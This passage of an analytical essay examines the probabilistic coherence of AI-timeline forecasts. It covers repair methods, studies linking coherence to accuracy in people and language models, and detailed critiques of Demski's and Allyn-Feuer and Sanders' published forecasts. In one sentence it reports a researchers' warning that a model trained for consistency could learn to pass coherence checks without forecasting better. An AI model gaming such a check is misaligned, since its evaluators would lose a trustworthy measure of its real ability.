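Dividing the correction equally among the five numbers lowers the headline by only a fifth of the total correction, and a longer list would lower it even less. If the colleague split his 20% for a missing capability into four entries of 5%, his beliefs would be the same, but there would be eight numbers and each would fall by 2.5 points. The headline would drop only to 57.5%, while the total for a missing capability would drop from 20% to 10%.

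He can correct for this by giving higher weights to the numbers he trusts more. The rule then minimizes the weighted sum of squared changes, and each number's share of the 20 points is inversely proportional to its weight.

| | Original | Equal weights | Routes weighted four times as much | Headline weighted four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 60% | 56% | 50% | 58.8% |
| Missing capability | 20% | 16% | 17.5% | 15.3% |
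| Training inputs | 15% | 11% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 11% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| Lag before use | 10% | 6% | 7.5% | 5.3% |

He can base the weights on how far off he thinks each number might be. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, connect the method to a 1979 proposal by Lindley, Tversky and Brown, who treated a person's stated probabilities as a coherent set with random error added. On that view, each number's weight should be one divided by the square of its typical error. If the colleague thinks his headline could easily be 10 points off and each route 5 points off, each route gets four times the headline's weight, and the headline falls to 50%. The guaranteed gain then holds only for a score that uses the same weights.

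Equal weights assume that every number has an independent error of the same typical size, which seems wrong for a list of failure routes. An error of 4 points is small for a 60% headline forecast but large for a 10% route. And if splitting failure into causes inflates the routes' probabilities, it inflates most of them together, so their errors aren't independent. Someone who thinks this has happened should cut those probabilities by more than the standard repair does.

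### Are coherent people more accurate?

The theorem does not show whether people with coherent beliefs know more about the world. If they do, a forecaster whose numbers conflict has some reason to trust all of those numbers less.

Wright and his colleagues found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy in experiments published between 1987 and 1994. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that those experiments were too small to detect one. They also object that the scoring let errors in opposite directions cancel out for coherence but not for accuracy. Later studies did find a link. For example, superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of coherence.

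Most of the research tests whether repairing people's numbers makes them more accurate, which is a slightly different question. Predd and colleagues used five sets of forecasts in which each person judged 34 events. Ten were simple, such as one stock beating the market, and the other 24 joined two events with "and" or "or". The table gives the average squared error before and after the least-distance repair of each person's own answers. It also gives the gap between the average probability for events that happened and the average for events that didn't. A wider gap is better.

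| Forecasters | Error before | Error after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 business students, on stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 6 points | 11 points |
| 31 students, on the economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 15 points | 17 points |
| 29 basketball fans, on one game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 14 points | 19 points |
| 36 basketball fans, on another game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 14 points | 17 points |
| 17 Houston homeowners, on house prices and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 13 points | 21 points |

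The repair was mathematically guaranteed to reduce the errors. The gaps are better evidence, because they widened in all five groups and nothing guaranteed that they would. But after the repair, two of the groups still had errors above 0.25, the error from answering 50% to every question.

The same team's later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), lets experts skip events they would rather not judge. It reports accuracy gains competitive with those of other methods for combining forecasts.

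*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) also gave more weight to people whose answers needed less repair. In two experiments, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four linked statements on each of 60 topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Repairing and weighting the answers improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a plain average. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the data, along with data from another study, and found that coherence on one task did little to predict accuracy on a different one. A forecaster's general care with probabilities is therefore little evidence that she knows much about AI.

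Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested 50 British intelligence analysts on an invented case. The analysts read about four tribes and 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, and gave the probability that a detained person belonged to each tribe. Half of them used a structured method that intelligence agencies recommend, in which analysts rate each piece of evidence against each hypothesis. The four probabilities added up to 177% on average in that group and 154% in the other. The difference could be chance, but the structured method clearly didn't bring the total down to 100%.

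Least-distance repair cut the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging all 50 repaired answers cut it to 9 points, 61% below the original. When Mandel and colleagues repaired sets of four random probabilities the same way, the average error fell from 33 points to 21, a reduction close to the analysts' 35%. Repair reduced error by removing a known excess, which it does whether or not the forecaster knows anything. Giving more weight to the coherent analysts did slightly worse than a plain average.

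Collins and colleagues draw a distinction that may explain why the results differ. In some tasks, such as the one about the tribes, the right answer follows from the rules of probability, so breaking those rules directly causes error. In others, such as the one about the moon landing, coherence is only a sign that a person knows the subject. AI forecasts are much closer to the second kind, and coherence may be a weak sign of knowledge there.

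### Are coherent language models more accurate?

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of linked questions in separate sessions, which would be tedious with people. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared their violations of ten probability rules with their forecasting errors. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the models that broke a rule most also made the largest errors.

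| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, two steps | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Bounds for "or" statements | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The bounds for "or" statements allow the forecaster any headline from 3% to 75%, and keeping to them is almost no indication of accuracy here. Following the chain rule is a much better indication. This is a weak reason to ask her the harder conditional questions, though few models were tested and, as Paleka and colleagues point out, better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

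Paleka and colleagues also repaired the forecasts of one model, GPT-4o mini. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but not reliably on other rules, and they were not reliably more accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it guarantees a better total for a whole set of linked answers, and the team kept only the repaired answer to the original question. A forecaster is in a similar position, since she cares mostly about her headline forecast.

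The September 2026 stock-return study by Andrews and Sarkar covers 15 newer models. The guaranteed profit per dollar, which is 0.04 for the colleague's five numbers, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Average squared error varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, but a hundredfold difference in coherence went with a difference in error of at most about 10%.

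To measure how much links between questions hurt coherence, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed but chose some sets in which several answers had to add up exactly to another. The guaranteed profit rose by about 0.001 when the links were between two stocks and 0.002 when they were between two days. These increases are substantial for the model they used, GPT-OSS-120B, whose usual figure was 0.002. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers removed little of the incoherence. Equal-weight repair assumes that errors are random noise, but this model's errors weren't.

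Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The model became less coherent when a note with the question said that the person asking had a gut feeling of about 70%, or even that a phone battery was at 70%. People may react differently, but a forecaster would be wise to estimate the probability of each route without looking at her headline number.

### When agreement stops being a test

A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. If the colleague changes his headline to 40% and leaves the rest alone, his numbers add up to 100% whether the AI is two years away or fifty. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks.

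A more troublesome objection for anyone who has just revised a forecast is that coherence is evidence of careful thought only if people reach it without aiming at it. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost vanished, although it had no new information. Collins and colleagues found that coherence was less useful for weighting people's answers when the question format made coherence trivial. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

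The forecaster still has to revise something, but she can't count the resulting agreement between her headline and her list as support for either. She should keep a record of the original numbers, write down for each change a reason that would convince her even if there were no gap to close, and test the result on a number she didn't adjust.

Her 70% for the end of 2031 is such a number. Her two changes, an undisrupted range that ends in June 2030 and delays that total at most a year, let her keep the 60%. But they also mean that any AI due by the end of 2029 arrives by the end of 2030. Those cases make up 87.5% of the possibilities, so her forecast for the end of 2031 would have to be at least 87.5%. If she doesn't believe that, she can't use those changes to defend the 60%.

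Lowering the 60% headline figure for 2029 does better on the same test. If the routes are independent, her list gives 65% for 2031, close to the 70% she had already stated. If she keeps the 70% and lowers the 2029 figure to 40%, the yearly chance rises from about 16% before 2030 to 29% in the two years after. A rise is expected because her list is mostly delays. She therefore has most reason to change the 60%, unless she had the 70% in mind when she drew up the list for 2031.

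## Two published forecasts put through the check

The invented forecaster gave both a headline probability and a list of ways the forecast could fail. Real forecasters usually publish one or the other. In a written debate in mid-2025, Abram Demski defended a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 against Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, but gave almost no probabilities for the things that could prevent it. Two years earlier, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer, an AI product director at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, estimated ten factors and multiplied them. They took the result, 0.4%, as their forecast and gave no separate headline probability.

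### What Abram's 60% covers

Abram confirmed late in the exchange that he had stated three numbers, 60%, 50% and 30%. The 60% is for 2030 and the 50% is for 2029. Tsvi describes the event the 50% refers to as general intelligence that improves itself quickly and without bound. Abram prefers the term artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means AI that can do almost anything better than humans. Neither gave an exact date. Abram writes of ASI before 2030 in one place and of the five years to July 2030 in another.

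His event requires far more ability than the invented forecaster's, but it has no price limit and the system doesn't have to be for sale. One machine inside one company would count, so the lag between capability and use can't make his forecast fail.

Abram's two early figures imply a 20% chance that ASI arrives in the year between the two deadlines, if it hasn't arrived already. From mid-2025 to the earlier deadline, the average chance is 14% or 18% a year, depending on whether "by 2029" means the end or the start of that year. The yearly chance rises slightly, although he thinks growth in computing power may falter after 2028. This is a mild tension at most, because the two figures may not describe quite the same event.

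### The routes in the debate

Abram began with an extrapolation. He compared OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 to an elementary-school pupil, GPT-4 to an undergraduate and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus of 2024 to a graduate student. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Tsvi replied that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from human-written text. Abram conceded that this defeats his argument as stated.

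He still doubts that human data will hold AI back for long. A model that only imitates text can't do better than the text. Training on people's ratings of its answers raises the limit to what people can recognize as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it further, because a computer can check solutions that no human could have produced. Tsvi compares the recent gains to water from a dam upstream that is now fully open. There may be other dams, but nobody knows how many there are or when they will open.

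Tsvi is doubtful mainly because he thinks general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has had, of a kind that most researchers never have and a lucky one has once. He contrasts children, who work out what a chair is before learning the word, with language models, which mostly copy the concept from people. Abram answers with the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Entrants reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, which suggests to him that models need so much data because of where companies have put their effort. Tsvi thinks the result shows that models do much worse with less data.

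The argument about unnoticed obstacles came from Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live debate between Abram and Tsvi. People who worry about AI safety often complain that optimists fix each danger as someone names it but never deal with whatever produces the dangers. Mateusz made a similar complaint about Abram, who had an answer to every weakness of language models that Tsvi named but no general explanation of why the weaknesses kept appearing.

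Abram first replied that capability researchers, unlike safety researchers, get infinite retries, and Mateusz objected that a 2030 deadline limits them. Abram's second reply, that researchers needn't solve every problem themselves, is stronger. AI that gets good enough at AI research can take over that work, and faster research would allow more tries before 2030.

Finally, the forecast could fail for lack of money. Abram expects progress to slow sharply if investors lose confidence, and he thinks the funds for growth in training runs could run out around 2028.

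### What 60% allows

Abram never put a probability on most of these routes, but his headline forecast limits what those probabilities can be. He did estimate that if training runs grew to about 568 times their 2025 size by July 2030 and nothing else changed, the chance of ASI would be at most 10%. The rest of the probability in his forecast has to come from futures in which researchers also find better methods.

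| Headline | Each route, if all four are equal and independent | Each of the other three, if missing ideas get 30% | Chance that new methods succeed in time, if scale alone wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 5% | At least 56% |
| 50% | 16% | 11% | At least 44% |
| 30% | 26% | 25% | At least 22% |

Someone who gives missing ideas a 30% chance of blocking ASI can keep the 60% only by giving no more than 5% each to the human-data ceiling, a collapse in funding, and all the obstacles nobody has noticed combined. Those chances are very low for an invention with no precedent.

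The last column is just as hard to satisfy. Abram counts two big changes of method, chat training in November 2022 and reasoning models in September 2024, or about one every two years. If such changes keep arriving at random at that rate, there is a 90% chance of at least one more between July 2025 and the end of 2029, and a 66% chance of at least two. To give a total of 56%, a single new change would have to be enough 62% of the time. If two are needed, the pair would have to be enough 85% of the time. The required percentages would be higher still if the calculation left out changes that come too late to help, such as one in December 2029.

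AI that speeds up research could raise the rate. Abram thinks the field has a huge bottleneck between having an idea and building it, and imagines AI doing 30 years of graduate students' programming in a few weeks. Tsvi doubts that this would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because he thinks the labs are mostly working on something else.

Shared causes help Abram's forecast more. The human-data ceiling, the missing ideas and the unnoticed obstacles may all be the same problem, as Mateusz roughly suspects. If so, the forecast has only two ways to fail, research and money, and Abram's 60% leaves each a 22.5% chance of happening. He would still need to be 77.5% sure that researchers can get from the models of 2025 to superintelligence in about five years.

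Near the end of the debate, Abram asked himself whether one or two changes of method, or scale alone, would be enough by 2030. He said he wasn't sure, and that he was "down to something like 30%". The check worked as intended here, but some of the drop may be the effect of a long conversation with a sceptic. Abram had said at the outset that his median is decades away after talking to Tsvi, and only years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

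### The cliff after 2030

Abram has two reasons to lower the yearly chance of ASI sharply after 2030. Rapid growth in investment is expected to end, and if nothing dramatic has happened by 2030, that would be evidence against deep learning, the method behind all these models.

Tsvi finds the sharp drop in this forecast's yearly probability stranger than how high the probability gets. The drop implies that AI probably needs either one more increase in computing power or decades of work, with little chance of anything in between. He thinks it might need a bit of extra tinkering, or a lot. Turning money into machines can take longer than planned, and an insight can take years to produce results, so he would expect the yearly probability to fall gradually. He allows that a sharp drop could make sense for someone with a very specific method in mind, if its failure would also rule out everything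 similar, but says nobody has described such a method to him.

Abram's 10% for scale alone weakens his own case here. If at least 50 of his 60 points depend on new methods, the end of rapid growth in computing power can't produce a cliff unless new methods also dry up without it. (They might, since researchers need computing power for experiments.)

The argument from evidence is stronger when the headline probability is higher. Suppose he is 75% confident in deep learning and thinks that, if it is the right approach, it has an 80% chance of delivering by 2030. That gives his 60% headline, and a miss would cut his confidence in the approach to 37.5%. If he gives it only a 40% chance of delivering by then, the headline is 30% and a miss leaves his confidence at 64%, so lowering the headline also removed much of his reason for the cliff.

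### Tsvi's number

Tsvi puts the chance that the labs' current work leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. In the comments, he puts the chance of AGI by then from any source at 0.5% to 1%. The two estimates are consistent only if the 4% is a loose upper limit, since AGI from the labs' current work can't be more likely than AGI from any source.

Tsvi also has to argue for his forecast. For the chance of AGI to fall to 1%, each of four equal and independent routes would have to be about 68% likely to block it. Tsvi relies mostly on missing ideas, so that route alone has to be close to certain to block it. But when he restates his case in steps, he says only that general intelligence "probably" needs several new ideas, that there isn't strong evidence we have them, and that we should therefore take a fairly uninformed view and spread our probability widely. Spreading it evenly over a century would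 put about 5% in the first five years. To get below 1%, he has to know much more than that view assumes about how far away the ideas are.

He does have a reason to give the early years less than an even share, since people can't do much about missing ideas in a couple of years. It's hard to say whether that justifies a factor of five or ten.

### What has changed since the debate

The case for failure through lack of funding has weakened most, because Anthropic has listed on the stock market and computing capacity has kept growing. But Abram was worried about 2028 and after, so the main test is still to come.

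In 2025 Redwood Research lengthened its timeline for AI that can do AI research, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its own. Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if development goes at full speed. Superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at almost everything, could presumably also replace a company's programmers, so anyone who accepts Halstead's figure can't give superintelligence more than 60% by the same date. They could give it exactly 60% only if they were certain that an automated coder built by then would also lead to superintelligence by then.

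The evidence on missing ideas is harder to interpret because the two men disagree about what would count. In 2025, Tsvi named three things he didn't expect from language models in the next few years: inventing many mathematical concepts that interest mathematicians, doing insightful science unaided, and matching the models of the day with 300 times less training data (a factor he later thought should be 1,000 or 3,000). He gives less weight to high benchmark scores because benchmarks favour short tasks with clear feedback. Abram worries that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. Rising scores should therefore lower the probability of this route more for Abram than for Tsvi, and a model that passed one of Tsvi's tests should lower it for both.

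The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic point to another way an early-date forecast could fail, one the debate barely covers. Both men want all work on AGI to stop, but neither says how likely it is that someone will stop or slow it.

### The ten factors behind 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such AI must also be in use on a large scale by January 1, 2043, and called it transformative AGI.

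| Factor | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knows how yet, but effort is growing |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice and feedback |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Chips are far less efficient than brains |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | Robots still struggle with basic tasks |
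| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | AGI might need a billion silicon wafers, or only 100,000 |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | Governments would react to threats to jobs and security |
| Delay caused by AI doesn't derail it | 90% | Early, expensive AGI might warn people to slow down |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan would stop most production of AI chips |
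| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Engineered pandemics become easier to cause |
| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% | There is a 10% chance of one in 20 years, and half would cause too long a delay |

The five steps at the top multiply to about 1.1%. The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38%, and the product is 0.4%.

The derailments matter little to the conclusion, even though their probabilities add up to 85%. If nothing could derail AGI, the forecast would rise only to 1.1%, so it is low almost entirely because of the five steps.

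Of these, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider AGI becoming cheap enough to run the least likely, at 16%. They estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and they are 80% sure that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They think chips are about 100,000 times less efficient than brains and will improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. To make up the remaining factor of 1,000, AGI software would have to need at most a thousandth as many calculations as a brain. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the chance of that is about 17%, very close to their estimate.

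The estimate of what a brain does therefore matters, and critics in the online discussion of the paper thought it much too high. Sanders agreed that a figure 10 to 100 times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step. Even adding 20 points would raise the final result to only 0.9%.

### The argument over the derailments

One commenter raised three problems with how the factors fit together.

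The war factor depends heavily on Taiwan, where companies make most advanced chips today. But this factor assumes that chip production has already grown massively, and much of the new capacity would probably be elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories. The commenter also thought heavy regulation was less likely in a world where algorithms and hardware had advanced so fast, because regulation would have slowed them.

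The third problem is that a 62% chance of derailment is far too high if derailment has to come after the five steps are complete. If the steps have only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in most futures where they meet that date, they finish just before it, which leaves almost no time for a war or pandemic to follow. Alternatively, the steps can be read as what would have happened without any disruption. A pandemic in 2025 could then count, because it would have disrupted progress before the steps were complete.

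Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer meant the latter. But some of their reasons assume that AGI already exists, as when they ask the reader to imagine how Russia would react if the United States had invented it. Sanders replied that ordinary AGI would come well before the transformative kind, so it makes sense to ask what could go wrong in between. The commenter answered that the derailments then depend on one event while the steps describe another, so multiplying their probabilities doesn't straightforwardly give the probability of either event.

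This is a fault that anyone building a similar list could easily repeat, but it doesn't matter much here. Lowering the war risk from 30% to 10% raises the forecast from 0.4% to 0.5%.

### Steps that aren't necessary, and events that help

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew people would accuse them of the multiple-stage fallacy. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low result, but say they did not condition poorly or neglect parallel paths.

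Their defence on conditioning is fairly good. They say they raised their figures for chip factories and power plants because a world on its way to AGI would build them much faster, and raised the risks of war and regulation because such a world would also be more prone to both. If all ten numbers really are conditional, the chain rule justifies multiplying them to get 0.4%. If they were overall probabilities, the chance of all ten happening together could be anything up to 16%, the smallest of them.

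Their defence on parallel paths is weaker. They say they chose generic steps, and that their only strong assumption about technology is that AGI will run on electrically powered semiconductor chips. But another critic pointed out that progress on one step can make up for a shortfall in another. Better algorithms, for instance, need fewer chips. He compared the method to requiring five quantities all to be above average when only their total needs to be. If each is equally likely to be above or below its average, the total has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional, but that only accounts for steps tending to succeed together, and the critic's objection was that they needn't all succeed.

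The commenter who had raised the question of order also asked why the list has events that could derail AGI and none that could do the opposite. He proposed three "rerailing" events, each able to put a world back on course when it would otherwise have missed the date:

- an international race, like the one to build nuclear weapons
- an early AGI that costs too much for ordinary work but makes key scientific breakthroughs
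- an economic boom that floods AI with investment

He gave each a 5% chance. If they are independent, at least one happens about 14% of the time, so with rounded figures

P(transformative AGI by 2043) = 0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14.2%

That is more than 30 times the original forecast. The 5% is only an illustration. The best objection to it, which the commenter anticipated, is that if the chance of being on course is really 1%, most of the other scenarios miss the date by decades, and a boom or a race wouldn't be enough to close the gap. He replied that even 1% for each event would raise the forecast almost tenfold.

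His formula applies the 38% chance of avoiding derailment only to worlds that were on course from the start. But a world that a race has put back on course could still suffer a war or a depression. If those worlds face the same risks, his 14.2% falls to 5.7%.

| Change to the forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Risk from war falls from 30% to 10% | 0.5% |
| Estimate for the brain is 100 times lower | 0.9% |
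| Nothing can derail AGI | 1.1% |
| Faster learning and robots aren't necessary | 1.7% |
| Three rerailing events at 1% each, with the usual risk of derailment afterwards | 1.5% |
| Three rerailing events at 5% each, with the usual risk of derailment afterwards | 5.7% |
| Three rerailing events at 5% each, with no derailment afterwards | 14.2% |

Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't assigned any probability to such events, that doing so gives much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable to do so". This is a much larger concession than the one about Taiwan. A forecast of under 1% has to include a reason to think that the paths left off the list have a combined probability below 1%. Wording the steps generically doesn't provide that reason.

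### Comparing the two

Abram's headline forecast halved when he went through the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who began with a list of what had to go right, say the result surprised them and was far below what they would otherwise have guessed. In both cases, spelling out the requirements lowered the forecast. Doing so may have made all three better informed, but people also tend to give failure more weight once it is divided into parts, so the drop alone doesn't show that the lower number is better.

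Small omissions affect the two forecasts very unequally. If Abram forgot an independent failure route with a 3% chance of blocking ASI, his 60% falls to about 58%. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forgot a path that works in 3% of the futures they count as failures, their 0.4% rises to 3.4%, more than eight times as high. A forecaster defending a number that close to zero needs a nearly complete list of paths to success. Abram's 60%, by contrast, would be much too high if he had moderately underestimated several ordinary risks at once.

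The two forecasts are about different events, but they still conflict. If ASI has a 60% chance of existing by 2030 and transformative AGI has a 0.4% chance by 2043, then in more than 99% of the futures with ASI by 2030, it still isn't doing most human work at human cost by 2043. The revised figures, 30% for ASI and 5.7% for transformative AGI by the same dates, reduce the conflict, but the same would still have to be true in about four-fifths of those futures. A war or a ban could account for some of them. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how many ideas are missing and how much computing power AGI needs, which neither side can settle by adjusting its probabilities.
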